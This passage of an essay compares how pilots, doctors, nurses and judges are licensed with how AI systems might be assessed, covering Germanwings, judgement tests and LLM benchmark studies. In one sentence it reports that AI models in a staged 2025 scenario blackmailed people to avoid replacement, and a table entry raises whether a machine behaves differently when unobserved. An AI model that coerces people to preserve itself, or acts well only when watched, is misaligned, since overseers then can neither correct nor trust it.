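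Koopman's solution is to require good engineering as well as a road test. Engineers design an airliner carefully and use tests to confirm that the design process worked, rather than relying on test flights alone to show that it is safe. He calls this process a proxy for being 16 years old, but evidence about how a company works is still indirect evidence of how its car will decide. Koopman has moved the inference from the car to the people who built it. They had childhoods to learn from and the car did not, but a sound engineering process cannot show whether they put any of what they learned into the car.

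### Germanwings flight 9525

The assumptions behind a licence sometimes fail even for people. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain had left the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board.

Almost every check had suggested he was a good pilot. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, his instructors and examiners rated him above standard. None of the pilots and instructors interviewed who had flown with him in the preceding months had worried about his behaviour. Because he had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. Doctors examined him every year and saw no sign of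 a relapse.

The pilot became ill again in December 2014, five months after his last medical. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of the doctors treating him told the authorities, because German law strictly protected patients' confidentiality and gave little guidance on when public safety should override it. Between medicals, aviation authorities relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. He had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training and stood to lose his career, and his illness probably impaired the judgement he needed to report it.

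Engineers had designed the aircraft with the same confidence in pilots. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could resist an intruder, but the BEA found that the regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. Aviation medicine also tolerates a roughly 1% chance per year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. That reasoning fails if one pilot locks the other out. The investigators calculated that the target for dangerous mental illness should be at least a hundred times stricter, and doubted that closer assessment could meet it.

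Most of the specialists whom the BEA consulted thought that having a psychiatrist examine every pilot would achieve little. Sudden psychosis is rare and unpredictable, some illnesses leave no trace between episodes, and patients can hide their symptoms.

European regulators chose a milder measure. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* (2018) requires airlines to ensure that pilots have had a psychological assessment before they start flying regular services. Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, in *Annex III to Decision 2018/012/R* (2018) says that the assessment should cover cognitive abilities, personality traits, professional competence and social skills, and that airlines should not treat it as a clinical psychological evaluation. EASA presented these measures as a response to the Germanwings crash and the French report.

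The assessment probably would not have stopped this co-pilot, because he qualified to fly for Germanwings about six months before his symptoms returned. The same regulation requires airlines to offer pilots a confidential support programme that does not punish them for admitting a problem. This seems the more promising measure because it addresses the reasons pilots hide an illness, although Germanwings pilots already had access to such programmes and the investigators found no record that he had used them.

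Regulators still assume, then, that pilots want to live. The assumption is safe because nearly all the people who apply do, and regulators are right to rely on it because no available test would improve on it much.

Even if a machine had the right trait, that trait might not protect people as it does in a human. A pilot's wish to live protects the passengers because the pilot is in the same aircraft. Software loses nothing in a crash if another copy is running elsewhere. Giving the software a wish to survive would not help either. In a staged office scenario that Anthropic ran in 2025, AI models from several developers resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. An authority would do better to look for direct evidence that the software will not sacrifice the people in the aircraft, which is the assurance that a pilot's wish to live provides. A second controller could help, as a second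 pilot does, but only if it is different enough from the first, because two copies of one program may make the same mistake at the same moment.

### What a night nurse is assumed to know

To see how much such a search involves, suppose a hospital wants a machine to watch over a ward at night. The machine has a camera and microphones and can move between beds. The table lists some things that everyone expects of the nurse who does this job now. Several may come up during training, but examiners would not normally think to ask about them.

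| What people assume of the nurse | How someone might show it for a machine | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A thud behind the bathroom door means trouble | Play unfamiliar sounds in a mock ward, some harmless, and count misses and false alarms | Sounds that the testers did not imagine |
| Patients need their sleep | Count how often the machine wakes them, while requiring it to finish its rounds | Whether it knows when waking someone is worth it |
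| Silence can be a bad sign, as when a man who rings every hour stops ringing | Simulate patients whose habits change without setting off any alarm | Habits that take weeks to learn |
| A patient who asks for water for the fourth time may be frightened | Have actors play patients and experienced nurses rate the responses | Real patients who hide their fear better |
| A stranger beside the drug cupboard at 3 a.m. needs challenging | Stage intrusions, and include staff out of uniform | Intruders who know how the machine works |
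| Smoke in the corridor matters more than the medication round | Verify the priority if the software states it explicitly, and otherwise test it in scenarios | Emergencies that do not look like emergencies |
| It is time to wake the doctor | Present incomplete or contradictory cases and compare its requests for help with its errors | Cases unlike any in the test |
| The 4 a.m. check matters even if nobody will ever know about it | Compare its records with those of hidden sensors | Whether it can tell when someone is watching |

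Most of these tests are feasible, and some would be cheap. They might even produce better evidence about the machine than about a nurse, because a hospital can put the same system through 500 simulated nights but would struggle to find a nurse willing to do that. Other items don't apply, because the machine doesn't get bored during a night shift or need breaks.

Still, some items conflict, such as letting patients sleep and checking on the man who has stopped ringing. Engineers have begun to build tools to find such conflicts. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes how engineers derived rules for ALMI, an assistive-care robot, from broad principles such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. They based the rules on things the robot could detect, such as a person's failure to give assent. Software then checks the rules for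 conflicts, both in pairs and as a whole set. It can reveal that two rules conflict on the ward at night, but someone still has to decide which should take priority.

Like the human licence, the table starts from what nurses do well, so it will tend to miss mistakes that a machine can make but no nurse would. A machine might count a face on the television as a patient, or report that all is quiet because its microphone has failed. The hospital would need a second table, written by people who know how such machines fail.

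### Can anyone finish the list?

The natural objection is that nobody can complete a list like this, because every item has exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions, as in Kant's regress. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) supports the objection. Researchers asked experts on ethics and autonomous systems whether a robot's set of rules was missing any. The experts generally thought the rules correct, but their review still produced a new rule, which one expert then refined. Another rule needed more context, so the robot should now ask before acting if the user wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. Other reviewers would probably find more to add or change.

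The best reply is that human licensing never had a complete list of test items either. Authorities could expect candidates who did well on the examination to do well on items nobody had written down, because people share a biology and have a long upbringing. An authority needs a comparable reason to expect this of a machine, and sampling can provide part of that reason.

Suppose the authority collects a large pool of night-time situations, keeps it secret from the developer and draws 300 at random. A machine that mishandles 1% of the pool would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the machine mishandles less than 1% of the whole pool. But a 1% failure rate may be far too high for a busy ward, and the calculation covers only situations that somebody thought to put in the pool.

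The other part of the reply is that machines now learn things nobody has listed for them. Language models absorb a great deal of everyday knowledge from human writing, so the claim Charisi and colleagues made in 2017, that an artificial agent has no common sense unless someone programs it in, no longer holds. One measure of this knowledge is HellaSwag, a test that Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced in 2019. The test-taker reads the start of an ordinary activity and picks which of four continuations makes sense. People scored above 95%, while the best models of the time scored below 48%. Four years later OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4.

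The developer of a ward robot no longer has to tell it that patients sleep at night or that smoke suggests fire. A model that learned those things from text has probably also learned thousands of related facts that no assessor would think to list. This makes the fourth premise much more plausible for basic knowledge than it was when Fisher and colleagues wrote.

It does less for the other items. People seldom write down what is too obvious to mention, and text conveys little of how a failing engine feels through a pilot's seat. A model can also pick the sensible continuation on a test and then do something else on the ward. It does least for care, because knowing what a caring nurse would do at 4 a.m. doesn't establish that the machine will do it, and human writing also contains many accurate descriptions of negligence.

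The crucial question about any particular machine is whether success on the listed items predicts success on unlisted ones. An authority could investigate this by asking several teams to write situations independently, letting the developer see and correct the machine's failures on some teams' situations, and then testing the machine on the rest. If the machine still performs well on situations from teams whose work the developer never saw, the authority has some evidence for what licensing takes for granted in humans, that success on tested situations carries over to untested ones. If it does well only where the developer had a chance to prepare it, its results on the list are weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

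In that case the authority can still restrict what the machine does. IDA, an American defence research institute, proposes licensing a system only within the operating limits identified by testing. The ALMI paper treats stopping as a legitimate result when available technology cannot meet people's expectations. On the night ward, the hospital might let the machine listen for thuds and count breaths while a nurse on duty decides what they mean.

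## Examinations that try to test judgement directly

All four professions rely mainly on indirect evidence, but each also tests judgement directly somewhere. These tests are hard to write, partly because a difficult case may have no single right answer to mark against. Describing the case in words also gives candidates some details that they would otherwise have to notice for themselves.

### Ranking the options

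In a situational judgement test, candidates read about a problem at work and choose from or rank several responses. In one question, a junior doctor might smell alcohol on a colleague's breath at the start of a shift. The options could include confronting the colleague, telling the consultant, or waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. Experienced practitioners agree on an ideal order in advance, and candidates earn marks for coming close to it.

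Until 2023 Britain used a test like this to help allocate medical graduates to their first posts. When candidates ranked five responses, each response earned four marks in its ideal place and one mark fewer for every place it was out. A perfect ranking scored 20, one with the best two responses swapped scored 18, and one in exactly the reverse order still scored 8.

Reliability is how consistent a test's results would be with different cases or assessors. A test is unreliable if a graduate does well on 50 dilemmas on Monday and badly on a different 50 on Tuesday. According to *The validity of a behavioural multiple-mini-interview within an assessment centre*, 50-question tests for trainee GPs in Britain typically have a reliability of 0.80 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. At 0.81, the typical error in one person's score is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, of the standard deviation, which measures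 how widely candidates' scores spread. A test with this reliability can separate strong candidates from weak ones, but not two people close to the pass mark.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the quality the test is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without it. The dilemmas might consistently pick out people who know they ought to report the colleague, including some who would never do it. They may also pick out people with a certain temperament. *Assessing professionalism in mental health clinicians* notes that scores often correlate with personality traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. Conscientiousness probably helps a doctor to decide well, but agreeableness may keep a doctor from reporting a friend.

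The usual way to check these tests is to compare scores with later performance. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* (MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Webster and colleagues that combined 50 results from 26 studies and found an average correlation of 0.32. Scores therefore accounted for about a tenth of the differences in performance (0.32 squared is 0.10). Individual results ranged from 0.04 to 0.72, so calling an exam a situational judgement test does not guarantee that it predicts performance well.

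Nearly all of that evidence came from tests with fixed options. MacIntosh and colleagues reviewed tests in which candidates write or record their own answers. More than a million applicants have taken one such admissions test, Casper. Across 27 studies the average correlation was 0.22. It was 0.32 when the later measure covered similar qualities, such as professionalism, and 0.17 when it didn't. But only 17 of the 100 results came from evaluations in the workplace. Another 41 compared the test with other selection evaluations, and a correlation between two selection methods doesn't show that either predicts who will make a good nurse.

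Coaching can also make scores harder to interpret. Filip Lievens and colleagues (2012) studied applicants to medical school in Belgium and estimated that commercial coaching raised their scores by about half a standard deviation. The higher scores were deserved if the coaches taught applicants to handle dilemmas better, but the test became a poorer measure of judgement if they taught tricks such as avoiding any option containing the word "immediately". The same doubt arises when a developer trains a machine on similar questions.

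British researchers have argued over whether the graduates' test predicted disciplinary action. In *Evidence-based appraisal of situational judgement tests (revisited)*, Sahota, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) accused Amir Sam and other critics of misrepresenting the evidence. Sam's group had relied on a large dataset, but only 65 doctors in it had faced disciplinary action. One of Sahota's co-authors works for a company that designs such tests, which is a reason for caution, but the objection is sound because 65 cases are too few to rule out a modest link between scores and disciplinary action.

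### Agreeing with a panel

In a script concordance test, candidates judge how a new piece of information should change a doctor's mind. Bernard Charlin and colleagues developed the test in 2000 for cases in which competent doctors disagree, so more than one answer can earn credit.

Suppose a patient suddenly becomes breathless and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The chest X-ray is normal. Does that make a clot more likely or less? Ten experts answer on a scale from −2 to +2. The most popular answer earns one point, and every other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one.

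| Effect on the suspected clot | Experts choosing it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| −1, less likely | 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 0, no effect | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| +1, more likely | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| +2, much more likely | 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

Most of this panel reasoned that a normal X-ray makes pneumonia and a collapsed lung less likely, and therefore a clot more likely. Three thought the X-ray was weak evidence either way. The test score is the examinee's total across all questions. *Constructing a question bank based on script concordance approach* cites research that favours 25 cases with three questions each.

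This is an ingenious way to mark questions that have no agreed answer, but an answer can match the panel's and still be wrong. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, infer that examinees who closely match the experts are making the best use of the information, which is true only if the experts are doing so themselves. In the example, six experts think a clot has become more likely and one thinks it has become less likely. They cannot all be right, yet all their answers earn credit. If the whole panel shared an outdated belief, an examinee who answered according to the latest research would earn no credit.

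Matthew Lineberry and colleagues (2013) made this objection and found a way to game the scoring. Experts seldom choose the ends of the scale, so an examinee can score higher by avoiding them. Reanalysing a published test, they found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took it. In the example, answering 0 earns 0.6 of a point even if the examinee ignores the X-ray.

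Always answering 0 doesn't work as well on every test. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) simulated the strategy on three other tests. It beat random guessing by at least one standard deviation but still scored below the real examinees' average. Test writers can make the strategy less effective by including few questions on which most experts choose 0. Lineberry and colleagues also recommend a three-point scale, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist examinations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. If the ten experts' answers in the example are merged into three categories, "no effect" earns 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the lone dissenter's answer still earns some credit.

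Examiners have also proposed other ways to score the test. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) points out that the methods reflect different interpretations of what the test measures. This is a problem of construct validity, because two examiners could give the same test to the same students, score it differently and each report a result for "clinical reasoning".

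### Staged patients

In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, the candidate moves between rooms, facing a new problem in each, often with an actor playing the patient. An actor might also play a patient's daughter who asks the candidate not to tell her father he has cancer. The candidate has a few minutes, and an examiner fills in a checklist, gives an overall rating, or does both. Ronald Harden and colleagues at Dundee introduced the format in 1975, and British medical graduates now take an OSCE as part of their licensing assessment.

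The choice of marking sheet can change which candidates score best. Brian Hodges and colleagues (1999) put 14 students, 14 trainees and 14 experienced family doctors through two staged interviews. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores. The checklist gave marks for asking every question, so the experienced doctors lost checklist marks when they used their judgement to skip questions they thought didn't matter.

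In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and colleagues found that how well a doctor handled one case was a poor guide to how the same doctor would handle the next. An OSCE with only a few rooms is therefore unreliable. The finding also casts doubt on the idea that judgement is a single quality that a person either has or lacks, and so supports limiting a licence to the kinds of case the examiners sampled.

The best evidence for staged examinations comes from Canada. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took the national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, 17.1% of them had received at least one complaint that the regulator investigated and judged worth pursuing. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower for communicating with patients received 1.17 more such complaints per 100 doctors per year, an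 increase of 38%. The score still predicted complaints after the researchers adjusted for results on the written licensing examination, so the encounters with actors measured something that the written examination did not.

These are impressive results for an examination lasting a few hours. But they are stronger evidence about manner than about decisions, because patients can complain about rudeness more easily than about a diagnosis they cannot check. The written examination's score for clinical decision-making also predicted complaints, which suggests that written cases can measure some judgement too. The study covered only doctors who had obtained a licence.

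Other researchers have looked at patient outcomes. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) matched 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania to the licensing scores of the 2,525 foreign-trained doctors responsible for them. An extra 20 points on a written examination of clinical knowledge, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with about a 4% lower risk of death. Elizabeth Wenghofer and colleagues (2009) studied 208 doctors in Ontario whose practices other doctors had inspected. Those in the bottom quarter on the written licensing examination had more than three times the odds of an unacceptable assessment. Both studies support licensing examinations in general, but neither can separate judgement from knowledge. Examinations aren't the only predictor of trouble. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023)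 found a link between supervisors' low ratings and later complaints.

### Why the United States dropped its live examination

From 2004, American medical students also had to pass a staged examination. In Step 2 Clinical Skills, part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), they examined and diagnosed actors playing patients. The organisers suspended it in 2020 because of COVID-19 and planned to bring back an improved version within 12 to 18 months. In January 2021 they announced that it would not return (USMLE, 2021).

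The pandemic was only part of the reason for eliminating the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills examination. In a podcast from USMLE (2021), two officials said that no single factor had decided it, and mentioned the fee, the need to travel to one of six cities, and doubts about the examination's value. They had tried to design an online version but ran into problems with internet connections, supervision and equal access. The Texas Medical Association's *USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam Eliminated* called the examination a huge financial and logistical burden on students.

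People had doubted the examination's value for years. In 2013, Philip Lehman and Jason Guercio calculated that so few American students failed it twice that students together spent more than a million dollars for each double failure it identified. This was a strong argument about cost but a weaker one about validity, because an examination can also work by making medical schools teach something they would otherwise neglect, and a low failure rate doesn't show whether that has happened.

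USMLE ended Step 2 Clinical Skills for reasons other than a failure to measure clinical skill. It said that computer-based case simulations and questions about communication would continue to cover parts of that skill, but admitted that these did not replace the examination. In the same year, Canada stopped giving the examination that Tamblyn had studied. North America's regulators gave up their most realistic direct tests despite some of the best evidence for them, and now rely more on medical schools and supervisors to judge how doctors behave with patients.

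### Pilots and judges in role

In a pilot's practical test, the examiner builds a scenario around the tasks and risks in the FAA's standards. The applicant might plan a flight to a distant airport using that day's weather and the weights of imaginary passengers, one of whom is desperate to get to a wedding. During the flight, the examiner says that fog has closed the destination. The applicant has to pick another airport and estimate the heading to it, the arrival time and the fuel needed.

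The standards for the private pilot test set exact limits for skills such as steep turns, in which the applicant must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude. The standards set no such limit for the choice of airport, so the examiner decides whether it was sensible. The applicant also knows that something will go wrong during the test, which makes it easier to notice. The most revealing decision may be whether to take off in doubtful weather, which nobody has staged. An applicant who refuses to fly doesn't fail, because the examiner can postpone the rest of the test.

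Candidates for some judicial posts in England and Wales also take scenario tests and role-plays. In a scenario test, they read about hypothetical cases and explain how they would deal with them. In a role-play, they preside over a mock hearing in which actors play the parties. One party may have no lawyer and keep interrupting, while the other asks for an expensive delay that it would be unfair to refuse. The selection panel compares the performance with a list of competencies, which has included "exercising judgement".

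It is hard to find out whether the role-play works, though it looks like a good test because the candidate has to listen, keep order and decide all at once. Tamblyn could compare doctors' scores with complaints, but complaints against judges are mostly about conduct, and there is no agreed record of good decisions to compare with the panel's scores.

### The nursing examination of 2023

American nurses take the most ambitious of these tests. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) rebuilt its licensing examination, the NCLEX, in April 2023 to measure clinical judgement. NCSBN's chief executive, Philip Dickison, gave the reasons in an interview with Hansen, Shanks and Guback (2024). NCSBN had sent consultants to watch nurses at work and write down everything they saw. It concluded from some 2,500 pages of notes that about 65% of what a nurse does requires communication, problem-solving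 and clinical judgement. About 60% of disciplinary cases against first-year nurses involved the same abilities. Only about 20% of employers thought that new nurses had the clinical judgement they needed on their first day.

The new examination divides clinical judgement into six steps, and each case study has one question per step. In a sample from NCSBN's *The NGN Case Study* (2020), a 78-year-old woman arrives in the emergency department short of breath. She has had a fever for days, is coughing up green mucus, and recently left hospital after treatment for an irregular heartbeat. Her daughter says her mother sometimes seems confused.

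| Step | What the candidate does in the sample case |
|---|---|
| Recognise cues | Picks the four findings out of six that most need follow-up |
| Analyse cues | Marks whether each symptom fits pneumonia, a urinary infection or influenza |
| Prioritise hypotheses | Completes a sentence naming her greatest risk and the evidence for it |
| Generate solutions | Sorts five possible interventions into indicated, nonessential and contraindicated |
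| Take action | Picks three of the physician's five orders to carry out right away |
| Evaluate outcomes | Marks whether each new finding shows improvement, decline or no change |

The case changes between the third and fourth questions. At noon the daughter reports that her mother "isn't acting right". The woman is now hard to wake, and her blood pressure has dropped from 152/86 to 90/62. These are signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician orders a urinary catheter, an antibiotic, a chest scan, fluid through a drip and blood tests. Standard treatment for sepsis puts the fluid, the blood tests and the antibiotic first, with blood drawn before the antibiotic is given because the drug can hide the bacteria. The question doesn't ask for that order.

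Candidates can earn part of the marks, under rules described by ATI, a test-preparation company. When the question fixes the number of choices, as with the four findings, each correct choice earns a point. When candidates may tick as many boxes as they like, each wrong tick cancels a right one, which discourages ticking everything.

The sample shows that the format can test some of a nurse's judgement but not all of it. A candidate who has memorised the symptoms of pneumonia still has to realise at noon that pneumonia is no longer the main worry. However, the first question reveals that exactly four of the six findings matter, and the daughter's remark is already in the notes. On a ward, the nurse has to decide whether a worried relative's remark is worth writing down.

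NCSBN (2020) tries to include context by adding a layer to its model for conditions that affect a nurse's decision, such as time pressure and prior experience. Yet it also says that the model "neither defines nor redefines clinical judgment" and instead provides a way to measure it. This modest claim is slightly awkward, because a test's construct validity depends on what the measured quality is. On the Dreyfus account, experts often see what to do without going through separate steps. The model's six steps may therefore describe a careful beginner better than an expert, which is defensible in an examination for beginners.

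Judgement also makes up less of the examination than its publicity might suggest, at roughly a third of the questions that count in the shortest version. *Next Generation NCLEX* (Betts, Muntean and colleagues, 2022) explains that this version has 85 questions, of which 70 count. Three case studies supply 18 of the 70, and about a tenth of the other 52 also target judgement. A computer chooses questions to suit each candidate's ability and stops once there is 95% confidence that the candidate is above or below the pass mark. It combines the answers into one estimate of ability, so good knowledge can make up for poor judgement. Candidates who fail get a separate report on their clinical judgement, but nobody has to pass on judgement separately.

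More than 800,000 candidates tried the new questions before the launch. NCSBN threw out about half the responses because some people seemed to be looking at the questions without seriously trying to answer them. Dickison said that the new scoring cut measurement error by 25%. This is evidence of reliability, meaning that the examination places candidates more precisely on its scale, but it doesn't show that the scale measures judgement.

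The pass rate among first-time candidates educated in the United States then rose from 79.9% in 2022 to 88.6% in 2023 (*What's new to NCLEX?*, Becker's Hospital Review). Schwartz and Williams (2024) of NCSBN reported that it reached 94% in the first quarter of the new examination. Critics said that the test had become easier or that schools were teaching to it. The rate for all candidates, including people retaking the test and those educated abroad, later fell from 73.3% in 2024 to 69.1% in 2025 (*NCLEX pass rates dip in 2025*, Becker's Hospital Review).

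Wolters Kluwer's *The culture change imperative* lists several explanations NCSBN gave for the rise. Teachers had emphasised clinical judgement more, students were recovering from the pandemic, and people retaking the test, who tend to score lower, had hurried to do so before the change. Partial credit may have helped too. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes nursing textbooks, warned that the high scores could give students and teachers a false sense of security.

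Better nurses and an easier test would both raise the pass rate, so the pass rate cannot settle this argument. There is also no neutral place to set the pass mark. Dickison said that educators generally find the examination too hard and employers find it too easy, and NCSBN's board has to choose a point in between.

A study like Tamblyn's would be much more informative. NCSBN collects disciplinary records and has a separate clinical judgement score for at least some candidates. If it can calculate that score for everyone who passed, it could follow them through their first few years of practice and see whether low scorers make more of the mistakes that led it to rebuild the examination. It should also check whether the judgement questions predict those mistakes better than the ordinary questions do. If they don't, the case studies may only measure what the old examination already measured.

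## What an examination result shows when the candidate is a machine

When a nursing graduate passes the NCLEX, the state board concludes that she can probably cope with patients unlike any in the examination. The same result from a language model supports a weaker conclusion, because the board relies on two facts about people: they can't memorise very much, and those who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones.

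A person facing a few hundred questions drawn from the whole of medicine has to understand the subject, because nobody can memorise tens of thousands of old questions. A model's training data may include those questions, with answers and explanations, so the model may be recalling a right answer. ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark of the American medical licensing examination in 2023, according to *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*. That result is old, but the same doubt applies to newer models' scores.

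People who have one ability often have others, partly because they learned them together. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave the same test to 70 medical students, 38 trainee specialists and 47 specialists, whose average scores were 52, 71 and 77 respectively. A person who scores 77 has therefore probably spent years treating patients, and in that time has learned many things the test doesn't cover. The score doesn't support the same inference about a model, because the model has spent no time treating patients.

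Models can also combine strengths and weaknesses that would be odd to find together in a doctor. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on difficult diagnoses, including real emergency cases. Yet o1-preview, an early version of that model, did worse than senior trainees on a test of how doctors revise their opinions.

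### Recollection or reasoning

Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested how far models depend on familiar answers. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, and replaced each correct option with "none of the other answers". A clinician then checked the new versions and found 68 in which that option was correct, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

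PCMedProject's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models tested: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When the questions were altered, DeepSeek's model answered six fewer of the 68 correctly and Llama 26 fewer, going by the figures in Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*.

A model that had worked out the answer should have noticed that it was missing from the options. But the altered questions are also harder, because the candidate has to rule out every option instead of recognising a good one. Bedi's group tested only models, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from that extra difficulty. Giving the same 68 questions to doctors would help show how much. DeepSeek-R1's score fell only a little, which suggests that the weakness varies a great deal between models, and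 all six models tested are now old.

Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to the order of answer options. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and shuffled the options on most of the multiple-choice sets. On one small set, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 percentage points when the order changed and by only 2 when it stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 5 and 3 points. Moving an answer from B to D changes nothing about the patient, so a regulator should expect the score to stay the same.

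Writing new cases also guards against recollection. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* used cases written in Kenya, which are less likely to have been in a model's training data. Raters gave clinicians an average of 2.86 for following medical guidelines and gave the models between 4.25 and 4.72, with OpenAI's o3 the highest. These results make it hard to argue that models only repeat old examination answers. But the raters judged written responses, and a busy clinician may know more than she writes down.

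### Revising an opinion

The test on which o1-preview did badly comes from *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a preprint by McCoy and colleagues, who published the work in NEJM AI in 2025. They collected 750 script concordance questions, which give credit for agreeing with an expert panel, from ten sets. Nine of the sets were previously unreleased, which reduces the risk that the models had seen the questions. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 fully trained physicians.

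| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior trainees or trained physicians. ICT&health reports that McCoy attributes this gap to advanced models misjudging uncertainty, giving trivial details too much weight and failing to change their conclusions when the patient's information changes. Some training meant to make models more helpful has made their overconfidence worse.

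Overconfidence is a fault in a doctor, but this test may exaggerate its effect, because the scoring tends to favour answers near the middle of the scale. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to avoid extreme answers, without improving its medical judgement. It would be more useful to report separately how often a model revises in the wrong direction and how often it revises too far.

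These scores are for models from 2024. Warner and colleagues include McCoy's questions in their collection, on which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 rank highest overall. A high overall rank is weak evidence of a high score on McCoy's questions, because o1-preview usually beat GPT-4o on medical benchmarks but scored lower on these. The claim that models revise their opinions worse than doctors therefore needs to be tested again on each new generation of models.

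A study of 21 newer models seems at first to support McCoy. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, worked through 29 cases in stages (HealthManagement, *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*). They did well with full information but poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking (Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*). Every model failed more than 80% of the questions on this task (2 Minute Medicine, *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*).

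That seems to contradict the *Science* study, in which o1 did well on emergency patients. Much of the conflict may come from how the answers were marked. The Mass General Brigham researchers counted an answer as a failure unless it was completely correct, so a list with the right diagnosis and one mistake failed. One measure in the *Science* study was whether the list included the right diagnosis. Both rules are defensible, but a licensing authority would have to choose one before it could say whether a model had passed.

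### Cases that somebody has already written up

Real patients leave out facts that a written case supplies, so a doctor has to ask for them. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read about a medical problem, and some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what was wrong and what to do.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises a study in which models identified the condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to decide which symptoms to type in and which of the model's suggestions to believe, and the test of the model alone included neither decision.

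This is not simply a failure of the models, since a patient can also mislead a doctor. But a doctor who passes a written exam has usually passed a test with simulated patients too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes a similar test for models, which would check whether they ask the key questions first, correct a patient's unsafe plan and leave a usable handover for a clinician.

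The gap already affects many people. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. The paper describes a reply to a dizzy user that contains plenty of relevant medical information but leaves the one necessary step, asking the user a question, until the end. An examiner who marked only the medical content might pass this reply.

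A high score can also come from following rules well. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested a system for telephone triage, in which a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, a hospital visit, an appointment or care at home. A language model on its own chose correctly in 47% of 566 invented scenarios. When the researchers made a model work through the guidelines that nurses use, accuracy rose to 95%. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the system scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%.

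The result is good news for callers whose problems fit a guideline. But the researchers wrote the scenarios to test particular questions in the guidelines, so a system that follows the guidelines exactly ought to do well. The nurses, who scored 94.4%, can also notice when a caller fits none of the guidelines, and the system's 98% doesn't show whether it can do the same.

### The same appeal before judges and models

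Researchers have also given models cases that real judges decided in experiments. The best-known example, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), repeats a study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 American federal judges decided a war crimes appeal. The defendant had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

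Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was relevant to the appeal, but the defendant's later conduct was meant to be irrelevant.

Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions to GPT-4o 25 times. When the precedent supported conviction, the model upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time. About 40% of the judges given that version did so, as did about 91% of law students in a later study. Across all versions, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and showed no significant response to how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did the reverse.

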